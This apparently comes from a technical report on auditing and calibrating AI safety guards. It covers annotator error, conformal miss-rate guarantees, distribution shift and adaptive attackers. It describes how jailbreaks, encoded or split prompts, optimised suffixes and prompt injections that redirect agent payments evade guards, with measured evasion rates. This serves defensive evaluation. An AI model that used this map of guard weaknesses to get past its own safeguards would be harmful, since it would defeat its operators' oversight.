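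Majority voting removes many of the errors. If each annotator were independently wrong on 13% of prompts, which would produce about this level of agreement, the majority would be wrong on 4.6%. About 5% of the prompts labelled harmful would be harmless, so a perfect guard would appear to have 95% recall. The real error rate could be lower, because Rao and colleagues rechecked labels that conflicted with GPT-4's, or higher, because several annotators can misjudge the same borderline prompt. Small differences between guards with recall above 95% on this set are therefore weak evidence that one guard is better than another.

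Kappa can also be low because one label is rare, as *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) explains for its own labels. A rare label can't explain the kappa of 0.55, since WildGuardTest has nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. High raw agreement can also be misleading. Lin and colleagues report 96.1% agreement in a trial of 720 ToxicChat prompts, but the 3.9% disagreement is more than half as large as the share of prompts that were toxic.

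In a traffic audit, even a tiny reviewer error rate can distort the recall estimate because so many prompts are harmless. If reviewers in the earlier audit wrongly labeled 0.1% of harmless prompts as harmful, they would add about 990 false misses, and estimated recall would fall from 86% to 75%. Having several people check every apparent miss would remove most of these errors with little extra work, but it wouldn't recover harmful prompts that the first reviewer overlooked.

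Some disagreements over whether a prompt is harmful reflect different policies rather than mistakes. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) lists ToxicChat prompts that are labelled harmless but that classifiers trained on WildGuard's data flag as harmful, including a request for bikini wallpapers and one for a love story in which the girl dies. The paper considers the classifiers' decisions reasonable. If the auditors of the million prompts adopted a broader policy, they might count 7,000 flagged prompts and six of the 3,000 sampled unflagged ones as harmful, and estimated recall would be 78%. If a narrow policy gave counts of 5,000 and one instead, estimated recall would be 94%, even though the guard had made the same decisions.

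Estimated recall also depends on whether annotators judge the request or the chat model's reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, 53% of 6,000 prompts are labeled malicious, but only 8.5% produced a harmful reply from at least one of seven models.

### Using a language model as the annotator

A language model can label far more prompts than people can, but its errors need correcting. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula for this. If the model labels a share p of prompts as harmful, catches a share q<sub>1</sub> of harmful prompts and correctly passes a share q<sub>0</sub> of harmless ones, the estimated true share is

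θ = (p + q<sub>0</sub> − 1)/(q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1).

Suppose a model labels 0.6% of the 990,000 unflagged prompts as harmful, and that it correctly labels 80% of harmful prompts (q<sub>1</sub>) and 99.5% of harmless ones (q<sub>0</sub>). After correcting for the model's errors, an estimated 0.126% of the unflagged prompts are harmful. That is about 1,245 misses, so the guard's recall is 83%. If q<sub>0</sub> is really 99.45%, recall is 91%, and if it is 99.4%, the estimate is 100%. Measuring q<sub>0</sub> to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 76,000 human labels on harmless prompts, so the model would save far less work than it first appears to.

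q<sub>1</sub> is also uncertain, because the prompts that a guard missed are probably harder to recognise than the average harmful prompt. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked AI agents in production and caught about a fifth of their defects. In one test the model flagged nothing, so there was no signal for the formula to correct.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the model is a weak judge. The paper also considers prediction-powered inference, which starts with the average of a human-labelled sample and uses the model's labels on a larger set to reduce its noise. Alternatively, auditors can use the model's scores only to decide which prompts people should label, as in stratified sampling.

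Having people label the flagged prompts and a model label the rest can create another error, which *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls differential verification bias. If the model uses a narrower definition of harm than the people do, it will find too few of the guard's misses, and the guard's recall will be overestimated. Auditors can avoid this by having the same people label both groups under the same written policy, without seeing the guard's verdicts.

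## What a miss rate certified on curated prompts guarantees

An operator can use labelled harmful prompts to choose the guard's threshold as well as to measure its recall. Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that the miss rate stays under a chosen limit, however good or bad the guard is. This guarantee requires the calibration prompts and future harmful prompts to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined list is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this condition, but the prompts researchers write and those attackers send usually come from different populations.

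### Setting the threshold

Let α be the highest miss rate the operator will accept, and let a higher score mean that the guard considers a prompt more likely to be harmful. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n harmful prompts that the guard did not train on.
2. Score them and sort the scores in ascending order, s<sub>1</sub> ≤ s<sub>2</sub> ≤ … ≤ s<sub>n</sub>.
3. Calculate k, the integer part of α(n + 1).
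4. Flag every future prompt that scores at least s<sub>k</sub>.

With 999 calibration prompts and a limit of 5%, α(n + 1) is 50, so the threshold is the 50th lowest score. If no scores are tied, 49 of the prompts score below it.

To see why this works, add one new harmful prompt to the list. If all the scores differ, the new prompt is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking, because exchangeability leaves no reason for it to rank higher or lower than the others. The guard misses it only if it scores below s<sub>k</sub>, which means that it occupies one of the k lowest positions. Therefore

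P(miss) = k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

In the example, that is 50/1,000, or 5%. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) uses the same proof to limit how often a robot accepts steering when steering does harm.

Tied scores can only lower the miss rate, because the guard flags any prompt that scores exactly s<sub>k</sub>, but they can make the threshold more cautious than the limit requires. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied the method in reverse, calibrating on legitimate emails to limit false alarms in phishing detection. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so few thresholds were available. With a 1% limit, it flagged only 0.1% of legitimate emails, and its recall fell from 88.7% at an ordinary threshold to 56.4%. With a limit on misses, coarse scores would instead cause extra false alarms.

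The calculation uses only harmful prompts, so the guarantee still holds if their prevalence changes. It does not limit false alarms. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a system that warns when a robot is about to fail to grasp an object. With random numbers in place of its scores, the system still kept its miss rate within the limit, but it raised an alarm for 90% to 95% of the successful grasps.

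### How many harmful prompts are enough

The threshold exists only if k is at least 1, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 harmful prompts, a 1% limit needs 99, and a 0.1% limit needs 999. With 19 prompts, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, and a new prompt has a one in 20 chance of scoring lower. With 18, the operator can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% only by flagging everything.

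Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran into this minimum when testing 23 language models as judges for AI agents. Ray split 35 examples of policy violations in half, using 17 or 18 for calibration and the rest for testing. At a 5% limit, every judge had to block everything. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 examples are enough in practice to keep false alarms low at that limit.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected. The operator has only one such set and keeps the resulting threshold, so the guard's long-run miss rate may be higher or lower. If the prompts are independent draws and no scores are equal, this realised miss rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. When α(n + 1) is a whole number, its standard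 deviation is

√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) shows that this distribution depends only on the limit and the number of calibration examples, so the same table applies to every guard. These are the values for a 5% limit.

| Harmful prompts | k | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of realised miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|
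| 19 | 1 | 4.8 points | 0.1–17.6% |
| 99 | 5 | 2.2 points | 1.7–10.0% |
| 999 | 50 | 0.7 points | 3.7–6.4% |
| 9,999 | 500 | 0.2 points | 4.6–5.4% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. Even with that many, the actual miss rate exceeds 5% for about 48% of calibration sets, though rarely by much.

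An operator who wants more assurance can choose a stricter threshold. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, prefer this approach because a limit on the average still allows individual deployments to exceed it often. With 999 independent prompts, setting the threshold at the 39th lowest score instead of the 50th keeps the realised miss rate at or below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets. This kind of guarantee needs at least 59 harmful prompts, compared with 19 for a limit on the average.

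Jailbreak sets often contain fewer independent examples than their size suggests. In Piet and colleagues' benchmark, most examples are variations on 76 templates. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) warn about a similar problem with AI agents' tool calls in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, where several related examples can come from one episode. They recommend keeping one example per episode or scoring the episode as a whole. If an operator counts every variation of a template as a separate prompt, the realised miss rate can vary far more than the table indicates.

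### Tests where calibration data match use

Luo and colleagues also tested their method on a system that warns drivers when another car is about to come too close. For calibration, they used 50 to 70 unsafe situations from the nuScenes driving dataset. They randomly split the data into calibration and test parts 100 times, and the average miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting they tried. The false alarm rate stayed well below 1%. Calibration and test examples came from the same pool of recordings, so they met the exchangeability condition.

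In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result for guards that answer only "block" or "allow". These guards give no score, so there is no threshold to set. Jawad and colleagues instead had a language model write many versions of the guard's instructions and counted how many attacks each version missed on a separate certification set. They accepted a version only if a statistical upper limit on its miss rate was below the target, with a 10% risk of error.

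They repeated the process on 50 random splits of the prompt-injection benchmark BIPIA, with about 360 attacks in each certification set. With a 20% target, they found an acceptable version in 49 splits, and all 49 met the target on the test part. With a 30% target, they found one in all 50 splits, and all 50 met the target. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, so the method was conservative.

These experiments are good evidence that the guarantees hold when their assumptions are met. But a random split ensures that the assumptions are met, so a guard that passes such a test may still fail on prompts from other sources. Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying model can invalidate their certificate. A certificate from HarmBench would likewise cover only new prompts drawn in the same way as HarmBench's, and no deployed guard will receive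 prompts drawn that way.

### When real attacks differ from the calibration set

Adding curated prompts reduces sampling error but not distribution shift. As the calibration set grows, the threshold approaches the score that 5% of such prompts fall below. The share of real attacks below that score might be 2% or 40%, and an operator could not tell which even after calibrating on a million curated prompts. The share can differ greatly even between curated sets, as Waibl and colleagues found with published and handwritten prompts.

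A general bound on the damage uses the total variation distance. For calibration attacks with distribution P and real attacks with distribution Q, *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it as

TV(P, Q) = sup<sub>A</sub> |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where A ranges over all possible events and "sup" means the largest difference. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

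For any fixed threshold, a miss is one of these events, so its probability under Q can exceed its probability under P by at most TV(P, Q). Averaging over calibration sets gives

real miss rate ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

Rahman and colleagues give this bound for a threshold calibrated on one distribution and used on another. Bista and colleagues give the equivalent bound for false alarms. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a more general version, with a separate distance for each calibration example.

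In the earlier example, the guard missed more disguised requests than plain ones, and plain requests made up 90% of the curated set but only half of the real attacks. If the prompts within each kind have the same distribution in both sets and the two kinds don't overlap, the total variation distance is 0.4. A certified miss rate of 5% on the curated set then guarantees a miss rate of at most 45% on real attacks. The actual rate was 21%.

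The bound is often much looser than this, because total variation counts every difference between the prompts, even those that don't affect the guard. Bista and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to identify the source of each email in their collection, and it was right 97.7% of the time. If a classifier were that accurate on two equally common sources, their total variation distance would be at least 0.95. A 1% false-positive limit on one source would then guarantee only a limit of about 96% on the other. When Bista and colleagues calibrated on one email source and tested on another, the measured false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the target.

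Operators also don't know the distance between the two distributions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate without both probability densities, and nobody has the density of users' prompts. Rahman and colleagues consider the bound useful only when the distance is known or tightly bounded.

The guard's misses depend only on its scores, so an operator can replace total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions of scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) points out that this distance is often much smaller. But measuring it requires the scores of a representative sample of real attacks, and an operator who had that sample could count how many the guard missed.

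### Attacks missing from the calibration set

A mixture calculation is more informative than the bound if the operator can make a reasonable guess about the new attacks. Suppose that a share w of real attacks is of a kind absent from calibration, that the guard misses a share m of those, and that the other attacks resemble the calibration prompts. The expected miss rate is

(1 − w)α + wm.

If 30% of real attacks are new and the guard misses half of the new ones, a certified miss rate of 5% becomes 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50%, or 18.5%, on real attacks. The new attacks contribute 15 of those percentage points, and calibrating on more of the old attacks would not reduce that contribution. The table gives the result for other combinations, all with the same certified rate.

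| Share of attacks that are new | Guard misses 25% of them | Misses 50% | Misses 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0% | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 11.0% | 18.5% | 30.5% |
| 50% | 15.0% | 27.5% | 47.5% |

The pessimistic case in the last column is plausible, since Piet and colleagues' retrained detector missed about 90% of the attacks from two automated methods. Rewording a familiar request can also make a classifier much less accurate. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a small classifier trained only on plain prompts sorted them into harmless prompts and 13 kinds of harm with 78.5% accuracy, but was only 59.1% accurate on adversarial prompts from the same dataset. These figures include errors on harmless prompts and confusion between kinds of harm, so they aren't miss rates.

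Rahman and colleagues tested how a fixed threshold performs when the data differ from those used to set it. Their detectors look for cases where hidden instructions in an email or web page have changed part of an AI agent's action, such as the recipient of a payment. The researchers set one detector's threshold on attacks whose exact text appeared in what the agent read. When they removed that text, violations averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case, against a target of 2%.

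A shift doesn't always break the limit. Rahman and colleagues' method stayed within the 2% target without recalibration in all eight other tests with new attacks or models, and its worst violation rate was zero. This was partly because the method was very cautious, as it also interfered with about 31% of the harmless fields. Rahman and colleagues call the result empirical compliance and reserve the word "certificate" for data that meet the exchangeability condition. Qian and colleagues instead prove guarantees about detecting a shift, using a monitor that looks for unfamiliar attack methods in a series of attack prompts. They prove a limit on false alarms while the attacks come from a known method, and a minimum chance of detecting a new method that depends on how clearly it differs from every known one. Neither guarantee limits the guard's own miss rate.

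### An average over all attacks

Even without any shift, a 5% limit applies to the average miss rate over all harmful prompts, and the miss rate for a particular category may be much higher. If a category makes up a share p of harmful prompts, an average miss rate of α allows a miss rate of up to α/p in that category. A guard could meet a 5% limit while missing half of a category that makes up 10% of harmful prompts, or all of one that makes up 5%. This matters most when the rare category is also the most dangerous, as requests about biological weapons might be.

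Rahman and colleagues found an extreme case in the agent benchmark InjecAgent. They set a single limit of 10% for violations across all parts of an agent's actions. The overall rate was 2.9%, well below the limit, but the controller let through every attack on the fields that determine where an action goes, such as a payment's recipient.

The usual remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each category, but then every category needs enough examples. For a 5% limit, a policy with eleven categories would need at least 209 harmful prompts. To bring the standard deviation down to 0.7 points in every category, it would need almost 11,000. Rahman and colleagues had between zero and 22 fields containing passwords or other credentials in each calibration set, too few for their 1% limit. They combined these with other high-risk fields, so the certificate covers the group and not credentials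 alone.

Separate thresholds also blocked more useful work. When the system rejected every flagged action, the agents completed 27.4% of their tasks with a single limit on the average and 9.9% with separate limits, compared with 35.1% with no defence. An operator would have to decide whether stronger protection for rare categories was worth the drop in completed tasks.

Luo and colleagues note that their guarantee applies to each new case separately, so misses may also be correlated. This hardly matters to a driver who is likely to face at most one collision, but a company with a large fleet could see many failures at once. A chatbot operator faces the same risk as the company, because a guard that misses one copy of a popular jailbreak will probably miss thousands of near-identical copies on the same day, even if its average miss rate over a year is 5%.

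### Attackers who respond to the guard

The calculations so far treat real attacks as draws from a fixed, possibly unknown distribution. But an attacker who sees the guard block a prompt can reword it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance could be much lower, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

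Jawad and colleagues measured this with 30 attacks from BIPIA, counting an attack as successful if any reworded version got past the guard. In the main test, guards using instructions from two ordinary optimisation methods had missed 33% and 37% of attacks. With up to 100 attempts per attack, both guards let about 80% through. Guards using instructions certified at a 10% limit let through at most two of the 30 attacks (7%).

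The certified guard did well here, but it was unusually strict, blocking 42% of harmless texts in the main test. Two of only 30 attacks succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%. Jawad and colleagues present the experiment as a check on robustness, since their guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts.

Ray bounds the risk of a single decision when an attacker can make limited changes to the text that a guard reads. The risk is at most the certified miss rate plus the largest increase in that rate that such changes can cause. In Ray's tests, a short, fixed addition to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. Those tests used a threshold of 0.5 for every judge, so the increases could differ at calibrated thresholds.

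Correcting the calibration data for a known shift doesn't solve this problem either. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), an attacker influences a language model by choosing the messages it sees from other participants. The attacker can change those messages after seeing any estimate the defender makes, so the defender has no fixed distribution to estimate. A guarantee would have to cover the worst prompt the attacker could find. Ray's bound does this for limited changes, but it requires an upper limit on the increase in misses, and testing a guard against known attacks can establish only a lower limit.

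## Adjusting a certified threshold for real traffic

An operator who knows how real attacks differ from the curated ones can correct the calibration for the difference instead of relying on a loose general bound. But the correction works only under conditions that jailbreaks often violate.

### Weighting the calibration prompts

Ordinary conformal calibration counts every calibration prompt once. The weighted version, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, counts each prompt in proportion to how much likelier it is in real use than in the curated set. If a harmful prompt x has probability q(x) among real attacks and p(x) among curated ones, its weight is

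w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

Let W be the total weight of the calibration prompts and W(t) the weight of those that score below t. For a miss-rate limit α, the threshold for a new prompt x is the largest calibration score t that satisfies

w(x) + W(t) ≤ α(w(x) + W).

If every weight is 1, this gives the same threshold as the unweighted method. A prompt's weight may be so large that no score satisfies the inequality, in which case the guard must flag the prompt whatever its score.

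The guarantee covers real attacks on two conditions. First, the operator has to know the weights, although multiplying them all by the same factor makes no difference. Second, every kind of prompt found in real attacks must have some chance of appearing in the curated set. Otherwise p(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes a known shift of this kind as a somewhat restricted case.

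Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aircraft wing noise, with prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When they changed the mix of test cases, coverage (the share of true values inside the intervals) fell to 82.2%. Applying the correct weights raised it to 90.8%.

They also estimated the weights by training two classifiers to tell the two datasets apart. If a classifier gives a case a probability c of coming from the new data, the case's estimated weight is c/(1 − c). Average coverage with these weights was 91.0%. But each case had only five measurements, while a guard's internal representation of a prompt can have thousands of dimensions. The artificial shift also had exactly the form that one of the classifiers assumes.

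The weights are also hard to estimate for guards, because they compare harmful prompts in real traffic with curated harmful prompts. In principle, unlabelled traffic is enough to estimate them, provided the policy always gives the same text the same label. In practice, if 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a classifier that compares curated attacks with all traffic will mostly learn to tell attacks from ordinary prompts, and will learn very little about which attacks are more common in traffic.

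Uneven weights also reduce the amount of useful data. A common estimate of the effective number of calibration prompts is

(Σ w<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ w<sub>i</sub>².

For the wing measurements, weighted results varied about as much as unweighted results from a sample of that smaller size. Guarantees for a particular calibration set can weaken more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a small group has a weight of about 21 and everything else about 0.99. In any bound scaled by the largest weight, that calibration set counts as if it were about 21 times smaller.

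### A kind of attack with no calibration examples

In this invented example, an operator calibrates on 1,000 curated prompts with a 5% limit. The last two columns give the guard's miss rates before and after weighting.

| Kind of prompt | Curated set | Real attacks | Weight | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
| Role play | 20% | 40% | 2 | 17% | 9% |
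| Encoded text | 0% | 20% | undefined | 60% | 50% |
| Average over real attacks | | | | 19.6% | 14.0% |

Weighting counts the 800 plain requests as 400 and the 200 role-play prompts as 400. The lower threshold reduces the average miss rate on these two kinds to 5%. The effective number of prompts is 640, so the loss of precision is modest.

The calculation leaves out encoded prompts because the calibration data contains none. The lower threshold happens to help the guard catch more of them, but it still misses half, and the calibration data would be the same if the guard missed them all. Depending on how many encoded prompts the guard misses, its average miss rate over real attacks could be anywhere from 4% to 24%.

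Weighting by kind also assumes that curated role-play prompts resemble real ones. If attackers write longer or subtler ones, even the 5% for the first two kinds is unreliable.

If an operator could establish that at most, say, 2% of attacks are of kinds missing from the calibration data, it could assume that the detector misses all of them. To keep missed attacks within 5% overall, it would then calibrate for the remaining attacks to a limit of 3.06%, since 0.98 × 3.06% + 2% = 5%. If the missing kinds might exceed 5% of attacks, the operator can guarantee the 5% limit only by flagging everything. A monitor like the one Qian and colleagues built can show that recent attacks fit no known method, but it doesn't supply the missing examples.

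### Estimated weights on four safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested weighting on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. The study covers five kinds of shift: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English), harmful text inside long harmless text, public jailbreaks, and prompts with an optimised GCG suffix. Leong tested a shift monitor on all five, but weighting only on paraphrases, public jailbreaks and GCG suffixes.

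For each classifier, Leong trained a logistic regression on the classifier's internal representations to distinguish calibration prompts from shifted ones, and limited the resulting weights to between 0.1 and 10. For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the regression separated the two groups perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt an extremely low probability of belonging to the shifted group, so every weight was set to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights are equivalent to no weights, apart from a side effect of how the implementation counts the new prompt.

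The usual diagnostics would not reveal this failure. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which normally indicates that weighting has not reduced precision.

Leong then used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, to compress the representations to 32 dimensions. The table shows coverage on public jailbreaks against a target of 90%. The second and third columns are calculated from rounded differences, so they may be off by about a point.

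| Classifier | Before the shift | After, unweighted | Weighted, all dimensions | Weighted, 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% | not listed |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% | not listed |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% | 56% | 88.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% | 89.5% |

Leong reports that Llama Guard gained 33 points, from 55.5%, and ShieldGemma gained 20.5 points, from 69.0%. But ShieldGemma had already reached 76.5% with the failed weights, so the compression added only 13 of the 20.5 points.

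Llama Guard's recovery also rests on very little data. Its effective sample size fell to 19.6, and with so few examples the realised coverage would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points even under ideal conditions. The results also depend on using 32 dimensions. At 64 dimensions the weights for ShieldGemma collapsed again, and at 128 those for Llama Guard did too.

Coverage here is the share of prompts whose correct label is in the set of labels the system considers possible, which isn't the same as recall. A set with both labels counts as correct even though the system hasn't made a decision, and Leong didn't measure how often that happened. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the shifted ones were all harmful, so the experiment violates the overlap condition. The experiment is good evidence that weight estimation can fail unnoticed, but weak evidence that compression would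 restore a certified miss rate.

Other shifts reduced coverage more. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell to about 18%, and weighting in all dimensions raised it by 1.5 percentage points. Leong didn't test whether compression helps on these prompts.

In a control experiment, Leong split Text-Moderation's calibration data at random into two groups, so there was no shift to find. The regression still separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data, but did no better than chance on held-out data (an AUC of 0.53). An operator could run the same comparison on its own data before trusting the weights. Good separation on held-out data would suggest a real lack of overlap, which no estimator can fix.

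### Alarms that depend on the traffic mix

Leong's monitor compares the distribution of a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample. In 86.8% of 800 simulated runs, it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. But these streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is much easier to detect than a change among rare attacks. In a separate simulation with DeBERTa's scores, at least 20% of the stream had to come from the shifted data for the monitor to detect the shift 80% of the time. If 0.1% of a chatbot's prompts are harmful, those attacks could change completely without triggering the monitor.

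Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can trigger the drift monitor. When Leong combined 3,768 harmless prompts from general instructions, code, creative writing and other sources, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. These false alarms concern drift and are separate from the guard's false positives. Leong had already removed prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts.

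### Calibrated scores and reliable thresholds

A guard's score looks like a probability, so an operator might hope that more accurate probabilities would make the threshold more reliable. Expected calibration error measures that accuracy. Testers sort decisions into groups by the guard's confidence, then compare average confidence with the share of correct decisions in each group:

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub>/N) · |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|,

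where group m has n<sub>m</sub> of the N decisions. If a guard is 95% confident about 100 prompts and right about 80 of them, that group has an error of 15 points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, but its calibration error was 34.9% on those prompts, compared with 6.3% on HarmBench's plain requests.

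They find that guards are generally overconfident, but overconfidence can't explain most of WildGuard's 34.9% calibration error. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most 13.4% of its decisions can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than that share. If both figures come from the same decisions, at least 21.5 points must come from correct decisions made with too little confidence, and WildGuard's average confidence when right would be 75% or less. Many of the jailbreaks it caught may therefore have scored so close to the threshold that raising it moderately would let them through.

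In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors on one dataset and kept them fixed on others. Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, but the detectors' average confidence that a missed attack was safe was always at least 99%. On a set of emails and tables, one version of Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.91 on the 60 attacks but only 0.06 across all 838 texts, because most of the texts were harmless.

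Conformal calibration doesn't need accurate probabilities, because it uses only the order of the scores. If 60% of the prompts a guard scores at 0.9 are harmful, relabelling 0.9 as 0.6 would reduce the calibration error. But the 50th lowest calibration score would still belong to the same prompt, and the guard would flag the same prompts.

Several experiments confirm this:

- Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, applied temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, to general language models used as moderators. It cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision.
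- Bista and colleagues found that two kinds of rescaling left Claude's false-positive rate on emails at 4.0%, four times the target. Conformal calibration reduced it to 0.8%, and recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.
- *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) compared rescaled and original scores for images at matching thresholds. None of 127,428 decisions changed.

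A model can have low calibration error and still have poor recall. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but also the highest miss rate, 54%.

Rescaling can't protect a threshold from distribution shift. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of curated harmless prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chat model flagged more than 5% on real-user traffic. Thresholds set on either ToxicChat or WildChat transferred better to the other, though still imperfectly. For an operator without its own labelled traffic, real prompts from another service are therefore probably a better starting point than curated ones, at least for limiting false alarms.

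Sometimes changing the threshold will not help. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), thresholds set to target a 5% false-positive rate on one image-and-text benchmark flagged between 55.0% and 79.5% of harmless cases on another. The scores no longer ranked harmful cases above harmless ones, and no threshold came close to the recall of a classifier trained on the second benchmark.

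### Recalibrating on audited traffic

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate the threshold on harmful prompts from a random audit of recent traffic instead of curated prompts. This restores the guarantee as long as future attacks resemble those in the audit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from question answering, where a model answers only if it is confident enough. A change of prompt template raised the model's error rate to 20.3%, above the 10% limit. Recalibrating the threshold on examples with the new template reduced the rate to 6.7%.

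The main obstacle is getting enough labels. A 5% limit requires at least 19 harmful prompts. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, finding that many means labeling about 19,000 randomly sampled prompts, and finding a more useful 999 means labeling about a million.

If auditors sample flagged and unflagged prompts at different rates, weighted calibration can correct for the difference. The method requires known weights and overlap between the audited sample and the traffic. Both conditions are much easier to meet here than with curated prompts, because the operator chose the sampling rates and every prompt had a chance of selection.

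In the earlier audit of a million prompts, reviewers labelled 1,000 of the 10,000 flagged prompts and 3,000 of the 990,000 others. They found 600 harmful prompts in the flagged sample, each standing for 10 prompts, and three in the other sample, each standing for 330. The total weight of the harmful prompts is 6,990.

For a new prompt that scores below the old threshold, the weighted rule with a 5% limit allows a weight of 0.05 × (6,990 + 330), or 366. The new prompt uses 330 of that, and the remaining 36 is too little to let any of the three missed prompts score below the new threshold. The operator therefore has to lower the threshold to the lowest of their scores, which could cause a very large number of false alarms. If reviewers had found the three misses among only 2,500 labels, each would stand for 396 prompts, and the guard would have to flag everything.

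Reviewers found 603 harmful prompts in this audit, but the effective number is about 126. Scores from another classifier could help reviewers find more of the misses, as in stratified audits. Self-training needs no human labelling, but we can't certify a detector's miss rate using its own labels.

### Separate thresholds and continuous updates

A single threshold can be far too high for one kind of attack. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small classifier that gives GCG attacks an average score of 0.79 and Base64-encoded attacks 0.63, but prompts from DrAttack, which splits a request into parts, only 0.05. Its default threshold of 0.25 suits the first two, but it had to be lowered to 0.03 to catch every DrAttack prompt.

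An operator can use separate thresholds only if it can tell which one applies to a new prompt. This is feasible for categories such as the prompt's language or the type of customer. But incoming attacks aren't labelled by method, so the guard would have to detect that a prompt uses DrAttack first or apply the 0.03 threshold to every prompt. *Reflex-Guard* lists a 0.4-point loss in general recall at the lower threshold. Lowering a threshold can't reduce recall, so that figure is not a reliable measure of the lower threshold's drawbacks.

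Rahman and colleagues had an easier case, because each part of an AI agent's action has a known role. With a fixed threshold for each role, violations stayed between 0.5% and 1.0% through nine stages of gradual change, within the limit. They suggest measuring the shift regularly and recalibrating only when violations are about to exceed the limit. The shift is much harder to measure for a chatbot when attacks on it are rare and unlabelled.

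Online methods adjust the threshold continuously. Adaptive conformal inference loosens or tightens it after each decision, depending on whether the decision was right, so it needs the correct label every time. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* requires far fewer labels. For each prompt, the system randomly chooses whether to make a prediction or request the correct label. It uses these labels to estimate how well each threshold in a fixed list would have performed.

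In the experiment with WildGuard's plain and adversarial prompts, the method requested labels for about 5% of the prompts. Adaptive conformal inference produced somewhat smaller sets of possible labels at the same coverage, but the difference was surprisingly small given that it used every label.

The theoretical guarantee is weak for short streams. With T prompts, M thresholds and a coverage setting β, expected coverage is at least

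β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T<sup>1/3</sup>.

The subtracted term is about 25 percentage points for 6,404 adversarial prompts and 32 thresholds. For a million prompts, it is 4.7 points, and the method would require about 10,000 labels.

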